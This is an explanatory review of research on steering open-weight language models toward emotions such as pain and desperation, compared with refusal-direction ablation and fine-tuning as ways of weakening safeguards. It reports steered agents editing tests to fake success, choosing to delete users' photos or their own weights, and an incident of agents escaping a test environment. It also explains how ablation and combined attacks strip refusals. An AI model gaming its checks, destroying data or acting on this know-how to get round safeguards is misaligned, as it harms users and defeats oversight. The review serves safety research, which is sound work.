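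Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also measured how much task badness changes without steering. In Qwen's cheating runs, it rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical activation size over the ten turns before Qwen first edited a test. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the cheating, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable version of the task, while in runs that kept failing honestly it stayed at 5.6%. The effective steering doses were about ten times the natural rise, so natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without steering. Cheating also doesn't become inevitable at any level of task badness, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

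The strength of the steering doesn't limit an attacker, who can steer as hard as the model tolerates. It matters more to a company that runs an unmodified agent and wants to know whether distressing situations in ordinary use will make it cheat.

### Distress that needs no steering

Jhaveri and colleagues tested this question by rejecting the answers of an unmodified Gemma 3 27B. After up to seven rejections, the model could misbehave in a way that depended on the scenario: opening an off-limits answer key, claiming to have solved an unsolvable puzzle, going along with something untrue, or giving up. Misbehavior rose from 49% after seven neutral replies to 65% after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

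Steering the same model toward desperation did not reproduce this. Misbehavior fell from 45% to 41%, about the same change as with a random direction. The team used weak steering and calls the result weak evidence against a causal role for desperation. That seems fair, since steering had to be strong to have an effect in Qwen.

The model's internal reading for desperation, taken just before each opportunity, also helped to predict misbehavior. Each standard deviation increase in the reading added 0.27 to the log-odds of misbehavior, which multiplies the odds by about 1.31. That would raise a 50% chance of misbehaving to about 57%. The link is modest and doesn't show that desperation causes misbehavior. Seven rejections are also evidence that the model's own approaches have failed, and looking for another source of answers is a natural next step whether or not anything like distress is involved.

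Threats affect cheating much less than failure does. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), five models played word and number puzzles in which they could cheat by using a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug. Some prompts only told the model to win. Others promised reward and punishment, or said that the model's existence depended on winning and that it would be replaced if it failed. Cheating barely changed between these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under the greater threat. Harder puzzles increased cheating in most models and games.

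The experiment had only 30 games per model at each stress level, so it could have missed a small effect. But the pattern fits the other results. A threat at the start of a game contains no information about how the game is going, whereas task badness rises as failures accumulate. Tagliabue and colleagues found a similar split in the activations of 25 open-weight models. Repeated rejection scored 0.72 standard deviations above average on their direction for pain. Shutdown threats scored only 0.23 on pain but 0.70 on fear, and in their experiments steering toward fear did little.

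### Choosing to delete a user's photos

Tagliabue and colleagues tested harmful choices by describing two buttons to three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and requiring them to answer with the name of one. In the simplest version, one button permanently deleted the user's poems and the photos of their children, and the other flipped a switch connected to nothing. The 32B model never chose the deletion when unsteered, but chose it 75% of the time when steered toward pain.

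The team compared pain with other directions of the same size. These are the shares of first choices that went to the first option in each row, for the 32B model:

| Choice | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
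| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Carry out a harmful request, or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Send a false answer, or the accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Steering toward pain led the 32B and 72B models to delete photos or weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. The effect is fairly specific to pain, since no more than five of 100 additional random directions matched its effect on any of the four comparisons where the team tried them. The last row also shows that the 32B model did not choose the worse option every time.

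The result for the 72B model is less convincing. When steered toward pain, it deleted the photos 51% of the time when the alternative was to do nothing, about what random choice would produce. It also scored only 76.5% on simple two-option questions that it answered perfectly without steering, so it was often confused. The 32B model scored 99.6% on the same questions and answered as many factual questions correctly as it did without steering, so confusion is a less likely explanation for its choices.

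The team designed the experiment to test whether a model would choose a harmful action to end its pain, much as an injured animal might put up with something unpleasant to get a painkiller. In the original version, the model was told that the harmful button would also bring relief. The 32B model chose to delete the photos less often when relief was offered (55%) than when it wasn't (75%). When relief involved no harm, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered one (56% against 86%). Its choices therefore don't look like attempts to escape the pain.

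Steering toward pain seems to draw the 32B model toward naming the harmful button whichever question it is asked, which doesn't look like a wish to do harm. The team asked the model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Without steering, it always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. When steered toward pain, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of the prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

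### From buttons to real tasks

A model can choose a button with one word, but to delete somebody's photos, an agent has to find the files, write a working command and deal with errors, all while being steered. Small amounts of damage from steering add up over a long task. As a hypothetical example, if steering spoiled 2% of steps beyond repair, a 50-step task would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

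This is a serious concern here because the steering has to be almost strong enough to break the model before it changes the model's choices much. At half the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times that strength, the answers depended on the order of the buttons. The 32B model chose to delete the photos 40% of the time when that option came first and 71% when it came second. The range of strengths that affect choices without making them unreliable is therefore narrow, and it would probably be even narrower for a task with many steps.

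The buttons also present the model with a harmful option, such as destroying a photo album instead of turning on a lamp. In ordinary work, an agent would have to come up with the destruction by itself, so a tendency to name the harmful item on a list of two might never show up. The tested models also differed from the ones that people can download. Qwen 2.5 usually denied having feelings when asked about its state, so the team first trained it to stop doing so. Before this training, the 72B model pressed a button in only about one trial in ten.

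Without steering, hostile treatment did not lead the model to make these choices. In 140 conversations, a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed the model, and the team then offered it the button that deletes the photos. The model declined in all 560 trials, although such conversations do activate the pain direction. Milder harms might have given a different result, as the answer key did in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment.

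The impossible coding tasks are much closer to real work. Qwen3.6-27B used tools in a real codebase, and on the task where it nearly always cheated, it typically first edited a test at turn 45. Steering can therefore change what an agent does over a long session while leaving it able to work. But steering changed how soon the agent edited a test file, which is much less serious than destroying a user's data.

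### What an attacker would gain

The person who downloads and steers a model also gives it work, so an agent that cheats is cheating that person. If a criminal asks a steered agent for a program that breaks into a system and passes a set of checks, an agent that behaves as Qwen did will edit the checks and report success, and the criminal will have a program that doesn't work. The agent in the button test also acted against its user's interests, choosing to delete its own weights rather than turn on a lamp 88% of the time.

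In the button test, the choice closest to what an attacker wants is whether to carry out a harmful request or decline it. Steering toward pain raised the share of harmful choices from 9% to 60%, while steering toward sadness raised it to 58% and steering in a random direction raised it to 41%. Pain's 51-point increase was therefore about 19 points larger than the random direction's. The model only had to name the button that carried out the request, not write the instructions or code, so the 60% doesn't measure harmful compliance.

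If distress makes agents readier to break rules, an attacker might still find some use for it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their test environment and broke into another company's servers. They suggest that this kind of misbehavior is most likely late in long runs on tasks that an agent keeps failing. But nobody has shown that distress caused the incident, and steering Qwen toward task badness made it abandon difficult work sooner. Breaking into a well-defended system takes persistence, so an agent that looks for a shortcut after a few failures may well be worse at it.

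Steering would make more sense for someone who wants to harm the people using the model. They could offer a steered agent to the public as a free service and let it damage its users' work. This might be hard to catch from transcripts alone, since The Decoder reports that Claude, steered toward desperation, sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The effect on Qwen was easier to spot, because it wrote more about frustration and failure when the team added task badness. Still, whoever runs such a service already controls the software around the model and could delete users' files with a few lines of ordinary code, which would be more reliable than steering a model toward distress.

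## Is emotion itself responsible, or would other directions do the same?

Steering a model in directions unrelated to emotion can also weaken its safeguards, sometimes severely. A direction for "self-awareness" raised one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and a direction for a data format raised another's from 0% to 11.5%. Random directions usually weakened safeguards less, so the choice of direction matters, but there is little evidence so far that the direction has to represent an emotion.

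### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in 2024. Researchers find it in the same way as an affect direction, but with different text:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This gives several candidate directions, and researchers keep the one that best controls refusals on held-out requests. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Miao and colleagues found both effects in their two models, and both were larger than those of random controls.

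A single direction still only approximates refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on refusals in general, including those unrelated to safety, and found that even five directions together did not capture all of refusal.

An emotion direction might reduce refusals simply because it points partly against the refusal direction. The usual measure of this overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

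### Traits unrelated to emotion

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering direction's overlap with the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. The team used six open-weight models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built directions for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct, from multiple-choice questions. Each direction was the average activation on answers showing the trait minus the average on answers showing its opposite. None of the traits was an emotion, and the team chose them partly because they had no explicit connection to refusal.

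The team then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the team excluded incomprehensible answers. The results therefore measure harmful compliance, which most of the emotion experiments did not.

On plain requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. The jump from 4% to 42% came from steering Qwen2.5-14B toward "self-awareness". Across all traits and strengths, that model's rate changed by only 3.3 points on average. The changes were often much larger when the team combined steering with simple attack prompts.

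It was hard to predict a trait's effect from its name, as it was for single emotions. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant with harmful requests, as one might expect. But steering toward coordinating with other AIs or opposing LGBTQ rights made them less compliant.

A trait's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of how steering affected harmful compliance. For each trait, the team compared this overlap with how quickly harmful compliance rose as steering strength increased. On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models, so the more a trait pointed against refusal, the more it raised harmful compliance. With one type of attack prompt, it was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The exact values are uncertain because each correlation comes from only nine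 traits. The negative sign is more convincing, since it appeared in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. That holds for the Qwen models under attack prompts, but there was no clear trend with size on plain requests. Steering alone therefore won't necessarily affect a large model more than a small one.

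### Removing the overlap

A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the effect, so the team subtracted the part of each trait direction that lies along the refusal direction and steered with what was left. If the overlap were the only cause, the remaining direction should have had no effect on harmful compliance.

Emotion steering still had most of its original effect on harmful compliance. The average change shrank by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by about 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-14B on plain requests, it fell from 3.3 points to 2.5.

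This is surprising, given how well overlap predicted the results. The team offers two plausible explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so that a trait which opposes one tends to oppose the others, or the model's later layers may recreate the part that the team removed. A large overlap with the refusal direction is a good warning that steering will affect safety, but steering may still affect it when the overlap is small.

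### Steering toward a data format

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering that a developer might use to make a product more useful. One of their directions makes a model answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They built it from the difference between requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Steering with it raised the share of valid JSON answers in Llama-2-7B from 61% to 74%.

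The same kind of steering raised that model's rate of harmful compliance on the 400 HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%. A data format has essentially no valence or arousal, so this is a clear case of a direction unrelated to emotion weakening refusals.

Their other direction was meant to make models more willing to answer harmless questions. It had a larger effect, raising harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. This result is much less informative here because the team made the direction by finding the one that separates refusals from compliant answers and reversing its sign, so a drop in refusals was to be expected. Both kinds of steering also made existing attack prompts more effective.

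Steering toward a data format may weaken refusals by changing how an answer begins. The team found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few words of an answer, and a JSON answer normally opens with a bracket rather than "I can't". They also found that steering moved the activations on harmful requests toward those on harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, 58% of the harmful requests landed on the harmless side under format steering, and 61% under compliance steering. Such maps distort distances, so these percentages are only a rough indication.

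### Random directions

If steering in almost any direction weakened refusals, the direction's meaning would hardly matter. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rogue Scalpel*, using 100 harmful requests that none of their models complied with when unsteered. They steered each of several models in 1,000 random directions. Averaged over all directions and requests, harmful compliance rose from zero to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The study's February 2026 revision gives a range of 1–13% across models and requests, though some summaries still quote 2–27%.

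The team counted incoherent answers as safe, so incoherence doesn't explain these results. They also had people check 100 answers that their judging software had labeled harmful, and the reviewers agreed with 94 of the labels.

The results varied widely by direction and by type of request. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random directions produced harmful help on at least five of the 100 requests. The average rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% for those about sexual content.

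Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama toward 1,000 interpretable features, which are patterns that software had extracted from the model's activations and labelled with concepts such as "brand identity". The average harmful compliance was 4.6%, the same as for random directions. When both were tested on a single request with the same settings, the features raised harmful compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did. On average, interpretable directions were therefore only slightly more dangerous than random ones.

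This result is closer than it first appears to that of Sun and colleagues, whose nine sets of random directions moved refusal rates by no more than 2 to 3 points. The averages are not far apart, and steering strength probably explains much of the remaining difference. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no effect at moderate strength, but at very high strength one of them made refusals partly collapse. A test of only a few random directions can also easily miss the harmful ones, because the effect varies so much between directions.

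| Direction | Model | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher arousal | Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals | 86.5% | 59.5% | Sun and colleagues |
| Higher arousal | Qwen3-14B | Refusals | 89.5% | 67.0% | Sun and colleagues |
| "Self-awareness" | Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful compliance | 4% | 42% | Li and colleagues |
| JSON format | Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 0% | 11.5% | Xiong and colleagues |
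| Random, average | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 0% | 4.6% | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Random, average | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 0% | 3.8% | Korznikov and colleagues |

The table can't be used to rank the directions, because the models, requests, measures and steering strengths differ. It does show that directions other than emotion can also have large effects.

The evidence on arousal also has a gap, because Sun and colleagues report random controls for Llama but not for the two Qwen models, which needed much stronger pushes. The effect of a random push of that size on Qwen3-14B, the model with the most convincing result, is therefore unknown. Still, lowering arousal raised refusals, which suggests that the direction mattered, because general disruption would probably have reduced refusals whichever way the team pushed.

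### Can overlap with refusal explain the arousal result?

Sun and colleagues measured the angle between Llama's refusal direction and the plane of their valence and arousal axes. It was 86.5 degrees, which is close to a right angle. The angle limits how much a push within the plane can change the refusal component, meaning the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction:

largest change in refusal component = length of push × cos(86.5°) ≈ length of push × 0.06

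A push of length 10 within the plane therefore moves the activations along the refusal direction by at most about 0.6.

The refusal direction overlaps even less with arousal than with valence. Its coordinate is −0.021 on the arousal axis and −0.058 on the valence axis, so raising arousal by 10 lowers the refusal component by 0.21, while raising valence by 10 lowers it by 0.58. In the experiments, arousal was the more reliable way to reduce refusals, whereas valence should have been both stronger and more reliable if overlap were the explanation.

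The arousal axis's overlap of 0.021 with the refusal direction is also hard to distinguish from chance. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space of that size the overlap between a fixed direction and a random one typically differs from zero by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. This is only a rough guide, because real activations are not spread evenly across all the dimensions, but by this measure the valence axis overlaps with the refusal direction noticeably more than a random direction would.

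A rough estimate shows how much of the arousal effect the overlap could explain. When Sun and colleagues pushed directly against the refusal direction, at the same moderate strength that cut refusals to 59.5% for arousal, refusals fell by 84.5 points. Assuming that equal strengths mean pushes of equal length, the arousal push contained about 2.1% of that direct push. If refusals fell in proportion, the overlap would account for

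0.021 × 84.5 ≈ 1.8 points

out of a drop of 27. Refusals don't have to fall in proportion, of course. A fifth of the direct push might have been enough for the whole 84.5 points, in which case the estimate rises to about 9 points. That is still only a third of the observed drop.

The direct overlap is therefore probably a minor cause, but the refusal direction could still be involved. The calculation covers only the point where steering is applied. Later layers could turn a push along the arousal axis into a change along the refusal direction, as Li and colleagues suggest for the traits they studied. Researchers could check this by measuring the refusal component in the later layers while steering arousal.

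Korznikov and colleagues measured the overlap between the refusal direction and the 30 features that most often produced harmful answers. It averaged only 0.027, so these features did not seem to work by opposing refusal directly. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' strong correlations. One possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that moderate steering weakens refusals mostly when it opposes the refusal mechanism, while stronger steering disrupts that mechanism whatever direction it takes.

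Under the word-based explanation, steering can weaken safeguards without involving the refusal direction, by making stock refusal phrases less likely. This explanation also gives valence the larger role, but it isn't specific to emotion, since a direction for JSON, or for anything else that changes how an answer begins, could work in the same way.

### The case for pain

The best evidence that the specific emotion matters comes from the button tests, which measure harmful choices rather than refusals. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, repeated the choice between deleting a user's photos and turning on a lamp. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials when steered toward pain, but in 16% to 29% when steered toward sadness.

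The lower figure for pain, 80%, came from the model as Alibaba published it, so for this choice the effect doesn't depend on the extra training that Tagliabue and colleagues gave their models.

The refusal direction doesn't seem to explain the effect of pain either. Ferrara found that the pain and refusal directions had an overlap of 0.05 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering toward pain moved the activations along the refusal direction by about 3% of the distance between declined and benign requests in Llama and about 7% in Qwen. Ferrara cautions that overlap alone doesn't show what causes the behavior, and the experiments that removed the overlap with refusal from trait directions support that caution.

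Tagliabue and colleagues built their pain direction by contrasting pain with other unpleasant states, so its average overlap was only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When they built all the directions against the same neutral text instead, the overlaps rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Most of what a model represents in a painful passage is therefore common to other unpleasant emotions. The button tests show that the part specific to pain has a distinctive effect, which is a narrower claim than saying that pain makes models destructive and fear does not.

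### Controls that would settle it

Before comparing directions, researchers need to show that their method can change the behavior at all. *PRISM* (2026), a study of whether models fake good behavior when they think someone is monitoring them, used the refusal direction for this check. Removing it raised harmful compliance by 30.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 3.4 points in Qwen3-32B, so the team drew no causal conclusions from steering the Qwen model. Likewise, if an emotion has no effect in a test, an assessor can conclude little from that unless some other direction does have an effect.

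The same study shows why random controls are not enough. Steering Llama along a direction for faking raised compliance by 7.4 points per unit of strength. The team also built a control direction in a similar way, but only from answers in which the model refused, so it should not have contained any faking. Steering along this control raised compliance by 11.3 points per unit, so the first result does not show that the faking direction controlled faking. A random direction would not have exposed this problem, because it lacks whatever the two meaningful directions had in common.

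A comparable control for emotion would be a direction for something unemotional, built the same way from the same kind of text. Ferrara made directions for the ocean, bread and music, but only to test whether models could report what researchers had added to their activations. Steering models with these directions as they respond to harmful requests would show whether arousal has any effect that an ordinary topic does not.

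The pushes should also disrupt the model equally, which matching their lengths does not ensure. A model may barely react to a long push in one direction and break down after a short one in another. Ferrara adjusted each random direction until it changed the model's word probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. Sun and colleagues matched their random directions only by length, so some may have left the results unchanged because the model hardly reacted to them.

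Researchers could then remove the refusal direction from the arousal axis and repeat the test, and rebuild the axis from a different collection of text. If the new axis still reduced refusals while equally disruptive topic directions did not, and harmful compliance rose as refusals fell, there would be a good case that arousal itself weakens the safeguard. There would not be a good case if a topic direction, such as one for bread, reduced refusals just as much.

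## How does it compare with removing the refusal direction and with fine-tuning?

On the evidence so far, both alternatives weaken safeguards more than emotion steering does. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals to between 4% and 42% on four recent open-weight models. In the broadest set of tampering tests, at least one attack, usually fine-tuning, succeeded against each of 21 models. In the cleanest result for emotion steering, Qwen3-14B still refused two-thirds of harmful requests. Emotion steering might be better at changing what a model does unprompted, though the other methods change that too. No published test appears to combine emotion steering with either of them.

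### Two directions at the same strength

Sun and colleagues made the only direct comparison. They steered Llama-3.1-8B against its refusal direction at the same moderate strength they had used to raise arousal. Steering against refusal cut the refusal rate on HarmBench from 86.5% to 2%, while raising arousal cut it to about 59%, a drop about a third as large.

The team didn't report how many answers gave harmful help in either case, or how much of the output was broken at this strength. Equal strengths may not disrupt a model equally, so it would be fairer to steer in each direction as hard as the model tolerates and count the harmful answers. Arousal would probably still do worse, because it cut refusals to about 5% only at a strength that broke much of the output.

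Sun and colleagues see it as a drawback that the refusal direction made Llama refuse harmless requests. Refusals rose from 19.7% to 93.3% on one harmless test set and from 8.4% to 94.4% on the other. But these figures come from steering the model toward refusal, while an attacker would steer it away. Lowering arousal by the same amount also had nearly the same effect, raising refusals to 86% on both sets. These refusals therefore don't give someone trying to weaken a model a reason to prefer emotion steering.

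### Removing the refusal direction

Steering against the refusal direction subtracts a fixed amount of that direction from every activation. Refusal-direction ablation, which Arditi and colleagues demonstrated on 13 chat models in 2024, instead removes each activation's entire component along the direction.

Suppose each of a model's activations were a pair of numbers, the first being the refusal component. A harmful request might give (6, 2) and a harmless one (1, 2). Subtracting 4 from the first number gives (2, 2) and (−3, 2), so the harmful request still triggers some refusal and the harmless one gets an unusual activation. Ablation sets the first number to zero, giving (0, 2) for both. It doesn't require choosing a steering strength, and it barely changes activations that had little refusal in them. The same change can be made to the weights, and anyone who downloads the altered copy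 then gets a model that rarely refuses.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, measured how well this works on current models, using 972 harmful requests that had played no part in making the edits. Three kinds of edit based on a refusal direction gave very different results, and these are the lowest refusal rates that any of the three reached:

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, best of three edits |
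|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 40.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 41.7% |

A model's resistance to one edit is weak evidence that it would resist someone who can try several. Gemma and Olmo look fairly resistant to removing the refusal direction, and the simplest version of that edit failed completely on Gemma, which still refused 90.1% of the requests. But a different kind of weight edit, which doesn't rely on a refusal direction, left Gemma refusing only 0.6% and Olmo 10.8%.

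The individual figures are also noisy. When Young repeated the edits on two smaller models, changing little except the random starting point, the refusal rate moved by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. Newer models weren't consistently harder to alter than their predecessors. The newer Olmo was much harder, but the newer Mistral was about the same.

Refusals may survive partly because a single direction doesn't capture all of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's lack of an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, which suggests a shared core, but some components of refusal remained after ablation.

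*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. Steering against refusal worked less well when the model had to keep reasoning it had written without steering than when it could write new reasoning while steered. An attacker running the model on their own computer would normally be in the second situation. Young switched reasoning off, so the figures in the table may not carry over to models that use it.

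Ablation usually does little damage to a model's abilities. In Young's study, the main edits changed the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Stronger edits caused larger losses. A modified edit reduced Gemma-4-31B's refusals to about 20%, but also lowered its average score by 21 points.

An automatic classifier judged 75% of the edited models' non-refusals harmful, a figure that includes edits that don't use a refusal direction. Young also cites an experiment in which ablation raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Ablation makes a model more likely to comply without teaching it anything, and the same must be true of emotion steering.

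An attacker may not need to do any of this work, because Young found that other people had already published copies of nine of the study's ten original models with refusals removed. One such copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, a tenth of the rate of Young's best direction-based edit, and its average ability score was within a point of the original's. An attacker who uses emotion steering instead has to find the direction, choose a strength and run special software, and the resulting model probably refuses far more often.

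### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning attacks are older. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can undermine a model's safeguards even unintentionally. An attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it complies with new harmful requests too.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defenses. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discarded any attack that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, so a model that began at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%.

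The limit on lost ability makes these results more useful than a count of refusals. When no limit was applied, the attack that produced the highest harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B also cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model would score as very dangerous on a safety test but wouldn't be much help with anything difficult. Most of the emotion steering experiments have no comparable limit.

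Even with the limit in place, the worst attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. The various kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. The score reflects the quality of the answers as well as whether the model complied, so 0.8 doesn't mean that it complied 80% of the time. Of the nine attacks, the closest to steering was the only one that altered internal representations while the model ran. It had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues didn't test emotion steering.

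Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none is as recent as those in Young's study. A smaller set of runs suggests that larger models are no better protected. Under one type of fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that ablation takes less computing power than fine-tuning, since it needs no training, and does less damage to a model's answers to open-ended harmless questions. So an attacker without the resources to train a model could use either ablation or emotion steering.

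Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken safeguards. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a much larger effect in models trained to reason through mathematics or programming problems. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, but the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. Answers counted as harmful if they scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these figures probably include many mildly harmful answers.

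The models' reasoning often contributed to the problem. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested it. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. None of this training involved harmful examples, so a developer trying to improve a model's mathematics could accidentally remove more of its safeguards than deliberate emotion steering has so far.

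### The three methods side by side

The figures for emotion steering come from Sun and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues. The ablation figures come from Young, and most of the fine-tuning figures come from Hossain and colleagues. The models, requests and measures differ between studies, so the table can't rank the methods precisely.

| | Emotion steering | Refusal-direction ablation | Fine-tuning attack |
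|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on refusals | 86.5% to 59.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, 89.5% to 67% in Qwen3-14B | 74–90% to 4–42% in four recent models | No separate refusal rates, but average harmfulness scores of 0.76–0.84 |
| Quality of harmful answers | No evidence found for steering that lowers refusals | About 75% of answers that weren't refusals were harmful (includes other weight edits) | High, since the harmfulness score includes how specific and convincing answers are |
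| Loss of ability | Slight at light strength, no evidence found at the strengths that cut refusals most | Average score changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points (includes other weight edits) | Held to 10% by design, can be severe otherwise |
| Consistency across models | Same direction of effect in three models, but two needed a push about seven times stronger | Varies widely, and one edit failed on Gemma-4-31B | At least one tampering attack worked on each of 21 models, usually fine-tuning |
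| Persists in a shared copy | No, unless the copy comes with the direction and software to add it | Yes | Yes |
| Unprompted harmful actions | Cheating rose from 41% to 87% on one coding task in Qwen3.6-27B, with little or no rise in other tests | No evidence found | No evidence found on actions, but some training causes harmful answers to innocent questions |

The most important gap is in the second row, which leaves open whether arousal steering turned refusals into harmful answers of good quality or mostly into evasions. It would be a working attack in the first case, though weaker than the alternatives, and would hardly count as an attack in the second. The last row is the only one in which emotion steering has better evidence of an effect than the other two methods.

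### Can emotion steering change what a model is inclined to do?

Ablation and fine-tuning attacks make a model answer requests it would otherwise decline. The best argument for using emotion steering instead is that steering toward pain or failure changed what models chose to do when nobody had asked for harm. An attacker could also turn steering up, down or off in the middle of a task.

Sun and colleagues' results on sycophancy give this some support. On a test of political opinions, raising arousal increased the share of answers that matched the user's stated view from 78% to 84%. Steering along the refusal direction, whether toward or away from refusal, reduced that share. Raising arousal therefore seems to make Llama more agreeable in general, while steering away from refusal doesn't. The difference is small, though, and agreeing with a user's political views does little to help them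 commit a crime.

Ablation also changes a model's inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with publicly shared copies whose refusal direction had been removed. Each version used the same analyst reports to predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the coming week. The four versions made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks, including five attempts at each one. The original models never refused, so ablation had no refusals to remove.

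The altered copies nevertheless predicted a market rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. No version had any skill at predicting the market, so better judgment doesn't explain their optimism.

Fafuła argues against describing these models as disinhibited. A disinhibited model should presumably sound more sure of itself, but while Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's fell slightly, by 0.008. The study also had no copies with an equally large but unrelated edit, so it can't show that removing refusal specifically caused the optimism. Betting on a share price isn't a harmful action, but the result is still a warning that an ablated model may behave differently as an agent, in ways that a test of refusals wouldn't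 reveal.

Fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations much more. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power and society. Such a model can still refuse direct requests for harm, so this is another case of disinhibition in one sense but not the other. Cao and colleagues found that steering can produce more coherent harmful answers than fine-tuning, but they took their steering direction from a fine-tuned model, not from an emotion.

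Emotion steering is therefore not the only way to change what a model is inclined to do. It is also simpler for an attacker to stop a model from refusing and then tell it to do the harmful task. This is more precise than making the model desperate and hoping it misbehaves in the way the attacker wants.

### Would a combination do more?

Tagliabue and colleagues seem to have come closest to testing a combination. In their experiment with the photo-deleting button, they steered models that had been given extra training. But that training wasn't meant to weaken safeguards, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a deliberate combination would do.

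The effects of arousal steering and removing the refusal direction might add up. In Llama, the refusal direction is almost at right angles to the valence and arousal axes, so removing it would leave arousal steering nearly intact at the point where the steering is applied. If arousal steering works through a separate mechanism, it could overcome some of the refusals that remain after the refusal direction is removed.

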